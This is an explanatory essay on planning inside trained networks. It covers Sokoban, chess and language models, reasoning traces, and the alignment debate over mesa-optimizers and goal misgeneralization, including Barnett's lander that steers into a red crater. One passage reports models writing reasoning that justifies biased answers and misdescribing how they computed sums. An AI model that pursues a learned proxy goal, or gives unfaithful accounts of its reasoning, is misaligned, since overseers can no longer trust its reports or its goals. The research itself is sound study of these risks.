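Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC network, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels, and looked inside it for a plan. They guessed that the network stored two things about every square:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto it
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it

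Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the network does later, so Bush and colleagues let it play 3,000 levels and recorded what happened on each square. They then trained probes to predict the values for a square from the 32 numbers that one layer held for it, and tested the probes on 1,000 other levels.

For comparison, the same kind of probe was trained on the board itself. The table gives the results for pushed boxes, using the network's second layer. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the probe finds most of the squares in a class and rarely assigns other squares to it.

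| Next push off the square | F1, probe on the network | F1, probe on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Up | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Down | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Left | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Right | 0.92 | 0.31 |

A probe that receives a single square of the board has very little information, so it is easy to outperform. When Bush and colleagues gave both probes a patch of three by three squares, the probe on the board reached about 0.4 for the four directions and the probe on the network reached 0.93 to 0.94. The network had evidently computed where the boxes would go and stored the result at those squares. Single-square probes for the player's steps were less accurate, at 0.80 to 0.84 in the third layer.

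Bush and colleagues also checked whether the network stored a list of the actions it would take on each upcoming move. Probes predicted the action a given number of moves ahead only slightly better from the network than from the board. So the plan seems to be a map of directions, much like the robot's distance labels, except that the Sokoban network fills in its map for each new level while it plays.

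### How the routes grow

To see how plans form, Bush and colleagues applied the probes after successive ticks and drew the results as arrows. Fragments of routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several in one tick, until they joined, so they compare the process to a parallel search from both ends. Such a search saves work because each half only has to reach the middle, and it suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

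Some routes changed before the player acted on them. In one level, the first arrows led a box down a corridor to the nearest target. A box in that corridor would have cut the player off from another box, and over the next few ticks the arrows shifted to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, two boxes initially had routes to the same target. One could reach only that target, and the other soon had a route to a different one.

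Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as the network evaluating its plans. The examples come from levels they designed to make plans easy to see, so they can't show how often this happens. A more systematic test used levels with one box and target at the mouth of a corridor and another pair at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns a point but blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the network needed no extra thinking time when the corridor was 2 squares long, two moves of it when the corridor was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. One would expect this if a route had to grow back from the far end before it could affect the first push.

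Bush and colleagues also ran a test similar to the blocked-cell test from the robot grid. In five levels, they added a wall across a planned route after the first move, and the network formed a new route each time. In five others, they removed a wall to open a shorter route, and the network switched to it in three. They suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops working on them.

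### Editing the plan

A probe can detect a quantity that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the stored directions. Each probe had learned a pattern of 32 numbers for each class. Adding the "never" pattern to a square should make the network treat that square as one it will not use.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could reach a target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the network took the short route. The edits marked the short route as "never" and added the direction that led into the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers made the same edits with random patterns of similar size.

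| Edited layer | Player's path, learned pattern | Player's path, random pattern | Box's route, learned pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random patterns' effects on the player's path varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some of them must have diverted the player often. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short path can make the network choose another. The clearest result is for the box's route in the third layer, where the learned patterns worked in 81% of cases and the random ones in 4%.

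Edits could also replace extra thinking time. In another 200 levels, where the obvious first push blocked a corridor, the network solved none without extra time. Editing its second layer to mark the player's step into the corridor led it to solve most of them.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found much the same in a DRC network they trained themselves, for eight times as long. The two studies share one author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso. A probe on this second network predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Edits to single steps in difficult standard levels changed the box's direction as intended in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers excluded directions that would trap the box and counted a success if any other new direction worked. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed a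 better plan and followed it.

### Stalling for time

Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether the stored plans explained the gain from thinking time. They saved a copy of their network every million steps during early training, for 50 copies in all. For each one, they measured how accurately probes could read the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the copy solved when given five extra moves to think. The two measures rose together. Within a single level, the plan also became more accurate with each tick of extra time.

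Two abilities can grow together because the network is improving at everything, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the edits. The gain from extra time isn't a reliable sign of planning either. A DRC network with one layer and nine ticks solved only 0.8% more medium levels with extra time, although probes could read its plans and edits could change them.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra moves raised their network's success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that it solved only with this extra time, the network would otherwise push its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

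They also noticed that the network often walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step lowered its score. Making it stand still for six moves before it started removed about 75% of these circles. When the researchers replaced each circle with the same number of moves standing still, the network followed the same route as before for at least 30 more steps in 60% of levels. After they retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it used that option in place of many circles. These results are good evidence that the circles gave the network time to complete its plan.

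*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares Sokoban networks of different depths. A recurrent network with two layers began with less complete plans than one with four, but caught up over the next few moves. The best recurrent network had four layers and outscored the best non-recurrent one, which had eight. Carrying an unfinished plan over to the next move can evidently replace some of the computation within a move.

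### The circuit behind the plan

Probes can show that a plan exists, but they don't explain how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the connections in the network from the 2024 study. They could read the plan without probes because individual grids stood for directions. A high number on a square in a "push right" grid means that a box on that square will move right. They called these grids path channels and found that 59 of the network's 96 grids were of this kind.

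To test this, they erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 58%. Erasing the 37 other grids in the same way reduced it by 11%. Because erasing more grids could do more damage regardless of their type, they also erased 37 path channels at random, which reduced it by 41%.

The network builds a route by extending it from both ends. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is on square 7, so the plan needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 6. In a simplified version of the circuit, the network first marks square 1, where the box is, and square 6, next to the target. Its connections then spread each mark to the neighbouring square. The first round of spreading marks squares 2 and 5, and the second marks 3 and 4, which completes the route. Spreading from the box alone would have taken five rounds.

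Other connections let a route turn corners by passing a mark from one direction's grid to another's. These are weaker than the connections that continue straight ahead, so routes tend to turn only when something blocks the way. Walls and other boundaries add negative numbers that stop a route from growing through them.

When a box has two possible routes, the grids for different directions suppress one another. Suppose "down" has a strength of 0.52 and "right" has 0.48. If each round adds half their difference to the stronger and subtracts it from the weaker, the strengths become 0.54 and 0.46, 0.58 and 0.42, 0.66 and 0.34, and then 0.82 and 0.18. If strengths must stay between 0 and 1, the next round brings them to 1 and 0. In the real network, when Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between two such grids in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

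The same connections that extend a route can also retract it. In one level, a route growing back from the target reached a junction where it could go straight up or turn. It went straight, met a wall, turned, and met another wall. The negative number at the second wall then spread back along the route, weakening it as far as the junction, where the other branch took over. When the researchers made that number positive, the weakening stopped and the network drew its route through the wall.

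They repeated this test in 512 levels, at places where part of a plan had faded next to a negative number. When they made the number positive, the neighbouring part of the plan survived in 85% of cases in grids for the distant future and 49% in grids for the near future. The second figure may be lower because negative numbers in the near-future grids also help suppress rival routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starts. But the researchers can't explain how a network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why a small change far from a route sometimes alters that route.

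### Compared with imagination mode

As in the imagined shower, the Sokoban network revises an internal state that represents future actions, and that state then guides the network's behavior, though the steps in between differ.

| Step | Imagined shower | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Start | One pair of tap settings | Route fragments at boxes and targets |
| Each round | Both settings move so as to reduce the error | Fragments grow, merge, fade or suppress one another |
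| What the loop returns | The goals, as if the taps had reached them | The network's last state, together with the board |
| End | The error reaches zero | One connected route per box remains |
| Action | A higher unit reconnects the taps | The network has to act at every move |

The last row explains why the network walks in circles. Powers's hierarchy can disconnect the muscles while it imagines, but the Sokoban network can't disconnect its actions, so it learned to make harmless moves until the plan was ready.

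The Sokoban network's suppression between routes also differs from a control loop, because it amplifies small differences until one option wins. A control loop shrinks differences, which is why two units with references of 4 and 6 turns held the hot tap at 5. That kind of compromise wouldn't work when a box has to go either down or right. Two signals that compete as the routes do could provide the circuit that perceptual control theory lacks for choices like bus or taxi.

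The Sokoban network also differs from unit A in the shower by working backward from its goal in several steps instead of one. The last push determines where the push before it must end, and so on back to the box.

Powers's hierarchy would have to acquire such a circuit through reorganization. His arm model adjusted 196 weights by random drift. The DRC network has 1.29 million weights, and its training method estimates a useful direction of change for all of them together. By the calculation that gave 6% for 196 weights, an improving random change to 1.29 million weights would make about 0.07% as much progress as a change in the best direction. The hierarchy would therefore need to build the circuit from small parts that it could adjust separately. Repeating the same few connections on every square, as the DRC network does, would also reduce the number of weights to learn.

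This kind of planning may not need feedback. Bush and colleagues trained a network that passes each board through 24 blocks of layers once, with no loops and no memory between moves. Its planned box routes still became clearer up to about the tenth block, and the player's planned path up to about the sixteenth. A fixed stack of layers can apparently replace a loop that runs a limited number of times.

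### Search or relaxation?

The edits show that an internal state fixes a future course and causes the action, at least as a map of pushes and steps. The map only partly specifies their order. Separate grids for the near and distant future let two boxes cross the same square in different directions at different times.

The network also uses a partial model of what actions would do. Its connections encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the negative numbers keep routes out of walls. It doesn't need to predict complete boards. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a Sokoban system that comes closer to Taylor's loop because it predicts the complete boards its actions will produce. It receives a real observation only after every few actions. In one selected example, it solved a hard level in 17 actions after observing only the starting board.

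It is harder to tell whether the DRC network compares candidate plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search explicitly. They found no sign that it held several plans at once or stored a value for each plan. The benefit of thinking time also didn't match the number of positions that the A* search method had to explore, although a search that works from both ends in parallel might not match it either.

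Taufeeque and colleagues took the opposite view after tracing the circuit. They found that the network represents rival routes at the same time. Targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it, and the stronger route suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that these strengths act much like estimates of value, and they call the network a mesa-optimizer. It is hard to describe two complete, competing routes as a single candidate.

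A defender of relaxation could reply that the whole map is the candidate. Every number on it changes a little in response to its neighbours until the map settles, and no separate part of the network lists routes or ranks them. In the example with strengths a and b, the changes in both numbers lower a single quantity, −¼(a − b)², as relaxation requires. Extending this argument to the whole network would require a quantity that falls as the complete map settles, and the known circuit doesn't provide one.

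The way the network chooses between routes is better evidence for the defender. Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished routes in the network's starting state, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. So the network usually prefers short routes because they connect first, not because it compares the lengths of complete routes.

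Still, explicit search doesn't have to compare the lengths of routes. A program that explores several routes in parallel, drops those that hit walls and accepts the first to arrive produces candidates and chooses among them by a test. The DRC network does this with fragments of routes, so it meets the definition of explicit search in a weak form, although it has no separately built planner and searches through many small adjustments like those of relaxation.

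This combination lets the network abandon many routes that look good locally but fail, as it did when it retreated from the wall. It can also get stuck, as it did when it kept a longer route after a shorter one had opened. In zigzag corridors, the network solved boards of up to 15 by 15 squares but none larger, however long it ran, because the signal faded as the route grew. Multiplying the strength of the recurrent connections by 1.2 let it solve boards of up to 25 by 25. At 1.4, on one board of 40 by 40, the plan became stuck in a loop and other parts of the map changed chaotically, much as a control loop becomes unstable when its gain is too high.

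## Chess and language networks: look-ahead in one pass, and output fed back as input

The Sokoban network without loops suggests that one pass through enough layers can do some planning. Chess is harder because the player has to allow for an opponent's replies. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network, normally uses its network to guide a tree search. When researchers switched the search off, the network received one board, passed it through 15 layers and gave a probability for every legal move. It reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess this way.

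### Future moves in a single pass

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network looks ahead or only recognises familiar patterns. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and White checkmates with a rook. If the network looks ahead, the rook move should affect its choice of the knight move.

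The network keeps separate numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could alter one square at a time. For each puzzle, they made a slightly different board that strongly changed the network's move scores. They then ran the network on the original puzzle, but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the other board.

When they did this in layer 10 to the square where the player's second move would land, the average effect on the correct first move was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the one they had changed on the board and the first move's own square, had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

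They also found a component that carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's. The component has 4,096 connections between squares, and cutting the one between these two squares did more damage than cutting the other 4,095 together. In over 10% of puzzles, the effect was equivalent to the correct move's probability dropping from 50% to 18% or lower. A probe could read the player's second move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy.

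This is good causal evidence of look-ahead, at least in puzzles chosen because they seem to need it. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this in 609 puzzles with two good lines. The network gave each line's first move a probability of about one half. Interfering with a later move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Probabilities must sum to one, so weakening either option automatically raises the other's probability. The result still shows that the later moves in each line support that line's first move, which a comparison of lines would require.

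Cruz also found signs of the player's third and fourth moves, although probes read the fourth with low accuracy. The effects depended heavily on how the squares in a line were arranged, and Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. The two may be compatible, because a network that represents where a move leads and uses this to choose the move is looking ahead, even if it only does so in familiar types of position.

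### Finding the right move and playing another

The network sometimes finds a winning move and then plays something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out for each layer which move the network would play if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output did not. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate.

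When they repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles, look-ahead was working much as usual. They suspected that the last layers were overriding it with a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they altered the network's state near the end so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had previously failed and to fail 129 that it had previously solved.

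This is like the driver who chooses a route and then absent-mindedly drives to work. The network represents a future sequence of moves, which raises the probability of the right move, but habit determines which move it plays. So finding a plan inside a network isn't enough to predict its behaviour.

The network also has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a given board. In 97% of the overridden puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A program that searched by trying both moves on an imagined board and comparing the estimates would nearly always have chosen correctly. Leela's full engine does something similar on a larger scale, and Sandmann and colleagues found that it solves these puzzles given enough time.

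### Choosing the rhyme first

A language model runs one pass for each token (a word or part of a word), and later passes can use the numbers computed in earlier passes. A line of verse therefore takes several passes. The model could select the rhyme word before it starts the line or only when it reaches the end.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it a line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace the computation, they trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million features, or patterns of activity that often match a recognisable concept. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began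 the second line.

The researchers then altered these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line tended to end in "habit", and the words leading up to it also changed. For this poem, the intervention worked only at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about moonlight, the model originally wrote about a peaceful night, but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

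Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the substitute model lacked the right features, or the language model doesn't always plan. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

Studies of other models disagree about how common this kind of planning is. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The same model sometimes planned when writing code. In a program that sorted pairs by their second element, suppressing a feature for a later "1" made the model close a bracket too early, and the program failed.

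By contrast, in *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call implicit planning universal because they found it in 23 models, some with as few as 1 billion parameters. They altered each model's state at the end of the first line to favour a different rhyme, and the second line usually ended with that rhyme. In a separate test, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, and the model filled in that word. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words of the second line had helped prepare for it.

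*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports a weaker result with Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Altering the rhyme features produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the new words before the rhyme led up to it no better than the original words had. The largest model did plan over a shorter distance. When describing someone who handles financial records, it wrote "an" because it was about to write "accountant".

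Part of the disagreement is about where the plan is. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model from each of three families. When they replaced the state there with one from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of samples. The other models kept reading the last word of the first line as they wrote. A model that does this can rhyme "night" with "light" without having chosen "night" in advance.

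In most of their models, Maar and colleagues had to alter that same last word. This may have changed the sound the model was rhyming with rather than a word it had planned. Their test with the first line removed is better evidence because it shows that the wording leads towards the rhyme. But this could also happen if the model used the old rhyme at every step.

### Is the planned word a reference signal?

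The planned word in Claude 3.5 Haiku resembles a reference signal because it specifies an end, and the wording varies to reach it. However, these experiments changed the goal, and a system without feedback can also respond to a new goal. The results therefore don't show whether the model corrects errors as it works toward the planned word.

To test for control, an experimenter would disturb the line without changing the goal. For example, forcing the word "fierce" after "His hunger was" would make the original ending no longer fit. A controller should still find a way to end the line with "rabbit", whichever of many words is forced. It should no longer do so when the experimenter suppresses the "rabbit" features at the line break. Otherwise, the model might just be selecting any word that rhymes with "grab it".

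Hanna and Ameisen came close to such a test when they gave models a line written for one rhyme and steered them towards another. The models produced the new rhyme about as often as after a line written for it. But they had only one word left to write, so there was no other wording to correct.

A different experiment did find correction after a disturbance. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain things while pushing their internal state towards an unrelated concept. In one run, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while the researchers artificially activated features for body positions. It began by writing about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation, even though the researchers were still activating those features.

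Such restarts improved the answer in 3.8% of 4,877 runs with Llama-3.3-70B, and in under 1% of runs with four smaller models. Without the push, the models never restarted in 7,892 runs. Adding an instruction to notice and correct digressions raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of improved answers from 3.8% to 14.8%.

McKenzie and colleagues also gave the model an off-topic beginning without altering its internal state. It restarted more often, in 7% to 13.5% of runs, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. So the model seems to detect the error largely from the text already in its answer. This is feedback, with the question as the reference, but it is far less reliable than a control loop, though the count leaves out corrections the model made without announcing them.

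### Output that returns as input

Each token a language model writes becomes part of the input for its next pass, which creates a loop that a single pass lacks. Developers train reasoning models to use this loop at length, so that the models write out their working before they answer or act.

This resembles imagination mode, since the output comes back as input and nothing outside has changed yet. A reasoning model can also compute for longer before it acts, whereas the Sokoban network had to walk in circles while it finished its plan. But the resemblance is only an analogy, because Powers's circuit returns a goal as a perception, while the text fed back to a language model can contain a goal, a prediction, a calculation or an objection.

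The loop also shares a weakness with Powers's circuit. A model that writes "the cold tap is now open 4 turns" will get that sentence back as input even if the real tap has jammed at 3. Whether the text includes the jam depends on what the model has learned about taps and whether it uses that information.

Text can also hold a complete search. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and the target is 10:

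1. Multiply 2 by 5 to get 10. The 3 is still unused, and the combinations tried, 10 + 3 and 10 − 3, give 13 and 7. Go back.
2. Multiply 2 by 3 to get 6. With the 5, this leads to 11 or 1. Go back.
3. Add 2 and 3 to get 5. Adding the other 5 gives 10.

A model trained on such text learns to write out the dead ends as well as the solution. *ChainSearch* (2026) trains a model on similar puzzles, with the word BACK marking each return to an earlier state. A version of A* search produced the training examples, but the paper does not assume that the model runs A* or stores the alternatives internally. The model doesn't need to store them, because they are already in the text.

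This is explicit search if the model's choice depends on the evaluations it writes down. The model learned the procedure in training and carries it out in text, not in a separately programmed planner.

Training by reward can strengthen the procedure. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) found that models improved more at Countdown with this training if they already tended to check their work and backtrack. A small amount of additional training on example solutions gave these habits to models that lacked them. The examples helped even when their answers were wrong, which suggests that the models benefited more from the search pattern than from correct answers.

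### Do reasoning models search?

Language models at least sometimes search in their written reasoning without being told to. *TsuGO* (2026) gives models problems from the board game Go and tells them only the position, whose turn it is and the task. It then converts their written reasoning into a tree of candidate moves, simulated replies and judgments of who would win. The models switch between candidates and return to earlier ones. The sizes of the trees are hard to compare because some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning.

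The search trees can be shallow. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), the trees from every model tested contained more options for the model's first move than positions at any later depth. For most models, the numbers dropped rapidly after the opponent's first reply. A player who lists six moves and examines one reply to each can compare alternatives but may still miss a trap two moves later.

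Long reasoning doesn't always contain alternatives, either. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined three open models on five sets of problems. In 84% to 89% of runs, the model proposed only one distinct answer, and proposed it 5 to 9 times on average before stopping. Much of this text may be repeated checking. Still, a single answer doesn't rule out search, since the Countdown example contains two abandoned branches but only one proposed solution.

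Checking can be useful even without a second answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) looked at places where a model corrected an intermediate step. The proportion of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The model used 20% of the corrected steps to derive a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals.

How a model starts its reasoning can affect whether it goes back at all. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that openings such as "Okay" consistently led to longer reasoning with more checks, and to better results in mathematics. Going back helped with arithmetic under unusual rules but made answers to factual questions worse.

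It is harder to show that the written steps determine the answer. Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers biased models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. In those cases, the answer probably came before the reasoning. A model's explanation can also misdescribe how it computed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit, but when they asked how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1.

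That explanation came after the answer, so it doesn't show that steps written beforehand have no effect. In Countdown, later steps use the numbers that earlier steps produced, so those numbers probably make a difference. But a written search isn't enough to show that the search determined the answer. To test that, researchers would have to edit the text, for example by changing the evaluation of one candidate, and see whether the choice changed.

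Developers can also put a search program around a language model. The program keeps several partial solutions, has each one scored and continues with the best. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that describes reasoning in terms of control, concludes that such a search gives more flexibility but doesn't guarantee recovery from errors. If the scores are wrong, the program may drop the right solution and continue with bad ones.

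### The four questions for one pass and for the text loop

In a single pass, a network's internal state can fix part of a future course of action and affect the current action. In chess, that course lasts for only one move, because the network starts again from the new board on its next turn. In a language network, a rhyme planned at the line break can last longer, because later passes can still read it.

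The chess network also uses a partial model of what moves would do. Jenner and colleagues found components that follow the legal moves of knights, bishops and rooks. Blocking the ones that match the piece in the player's second move had a large effect in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Rhyming needs a simpler prediction about which words can lead naturally to "rabbit".

Two lines of play can be active in one pass through the chess network, as "rabbit" and "habit" can in the language network, and the output favours one of them. This meets the definition of explicit search in the same weak sense as the Sokoban network's competing routes. The pass can also find moves that look bad at first, such as giving up a knight to force checkmate. But it has a fixed number of layers, so it can't be extended to correct a wrong move.

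In the text loop, a written plan fixes a future course if the later output depends on the plan, and researchers have to test for that dependence case by case. The loop can include a model of the world, because the network can write a prediction of what an action will do and then reason from it, though the loop itself doesn't make the prediction accurate.

The text can hold many candidates and their evaluations. Some models compare them, although they often consider only one answer. A model can also leave a bad course and return to an earlier option, since the earlier options are still in the text. Unlike the thread on the north shore of the lake, it can switch directly to the southern route. But someone or something still has to propose that route, and a model that only restates its first answer will not find it.

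## Trained policies that pursue goals as controllers: the debate in AI alignment

It matters in AI alignment whether a trained network searches, because the field's standard account of how a network could acquire its own goal starts from search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. If the resulting network is an optimizer too, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer and the objective of its search the mesa-objective.

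No one chooses the mesa-objective, so it can differ from the training objective that developers choose. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, the objective "reach something red" would earn the same rewards as "reach a door". In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that had learned to reach red things would go to the objects instead of the doors.

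### Why the definition requires search

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a system's internal algorithm, not its behaviour, makes it an optimizer. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but isn't trying to. Judging by behaviour alone, one can attribute an objective to anything. The bottle cap's objective would be to do whatever bottle caps do, which doesn't help predict anything. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and contrasted it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes goals to a system whenever doing so helps to predict it.

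Hubinger and colleagues write in a footnote that they are ultimately concerned about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a system that searches has enough structure to have such an objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary, or even sufficient, for having one.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, replied in *Selection vs Control* that people use the word "optimizer" for two different kinds of process. A selection process can try any option and get a score for each, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path and can't go back to try another. Each correction changes which corrections are possible later.

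Demski's examples form a rough scale from thermostats to chess programs. A thermostat has a sensor, an actuator and a rule for correcting the temperature. Real thermostats store their target, but a more complicated system of the same kind might not store its target in any one place, and Demski thinks of plants this way. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and compute its course from a formula. It would then have a model and an explicit goal, but no mesa-objective under the 2019 definition, because it doesn't search. A chess program is a controller with a selection process inside, since every move it plays counts but it searches to choose each one. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere before the chess program on this scale.

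In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski applies the distinction to trained models. A mesa-searcher runs an internal search. A mesa-controller is any model that steers effectively towards an objective, whether by search, thermostat-like feedback or memorised actions. Demski argues that equally effective searchers and controllers are equally concerning, because the consequences are the same. Demski also sees no obvious boundary between search and other methods, because there is a continuum from brute-force search to methods like Newton's, which repeatedly improves one guess, then to formulas that give an answer directly, and finally to lookup tables.

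Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that this definition of a mesa-controller covers any highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding models that are "totally myopic", such as a system that answers each question without steering anything beyond the answer. He was unsure how to define total myopia, however. The disputed cases are mesa-controllers that pursue an outcome over many steps without search.

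### Searching the world or a map of it

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, classifies optimizers by where their options are. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* gives the example of looking through a pile for the heaviest rock that weighs no more than a reference weight. One way is to compare each rock with the reference on a balance, discard any that are heavier, and keep the heaviest of the rest. Another is to weigh every rock first, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, and make the same comparisons there. The first method searches the territory and the second searches a map, although the procedure is the same. Wentworth counts thermostats and heat-seeking missiles as searching the territory, and route planners as searching a map.

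A map takes work to make and may contain errors, while the first method needs only a working balance. But people can use the spreadsheet to answer questions they hadn't thought of when they weighed the rocks. Wentworth therefore expects maps to be worth the effort when a system has to gather information before its task is known.

Imagination mode fits this scheme well, because Powers's switches let the same procedure run on a map instead of in the territory. Unit A in the shower example corrects the flow by the same rule whether the taps are real or imagined. Powers's direct connection gives the unit a poor map, in which every goal is already achieved, and Taylor's world model gives it a better one.

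Imagination mode is harder to place in Demski's scheme. Cold water on the way to the right temperature does no harm in imagination, and only the final tap settings count, as in a selection process. But unit A has only one pair of settings at a time, and its error determines the next step, as in a controller. Demski discusses a similar case, local search, which tries only small changes to its last attempt, and compares it to a controller working inside a search.

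| System | Does it search internally for a represented objective? | Selection or control? | Territory or map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Control | Territory |
| Missile that computes its course by formula | No | Control | Territory |
| Shower in imagination mode | Only if relaxation counts as search | Features of both | Map |
| Chess program with tree search | Yes | Control, with selection inside | Map |

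### A lander with the wrong goal

In *Malign generalization without internal search*, Matthew Barnett argues that a policy can go wrong in the way that worried Hubinger and colleagues without doing any search. Barnett imagines training an agent to land a simulated spacecraft. A landing pad is a patch of ground between two flags, but during training the pad is also always red. The agent might learn to check repeatedly where the red ground is and follow three rules:

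| Position of the red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

If the pad is blue after training and a nearby crater is red, the lander will steer itself competently into the crater. Barnett points out that the agent has not made a factual mistake, because it locates the red ground correctly. More knowledge of its surroundings therefore wouldn't correct its behavior.

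In perceptual control theory terms, the lander is a control unit that senses its horizontal distance from the red ground and has a reference signal of zero. Zero would also be the right reference for the distance from the pad. The fault is in the input function, which responds to colour instead of flags. So someone who found a reference signal inside a policy would not know the goal until they also found out what the matching perceptual signal represents.

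Barnett suggested that a similar set of rules could direct a much more capable agent, with subroutines that prove theorems or work out the fastest route to Paris. Hubinger replied in the comments that this would be an optimizer whose objective depends on a switch. Hubinger also expected, but was uncertain, that an agent capable enough to pose a serious risk would need optimization. Barnett answered that with enough special cases one can describe any agent as maximizing something, but that this explains nothing about how the agent works.

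Barnett's answer is convincing for the simple lander but less so for the capable version, which owes its abilities to search. But that search only serves the goal that the rules select, so looking for a bad objective in the search could still miss the cause of the problem.

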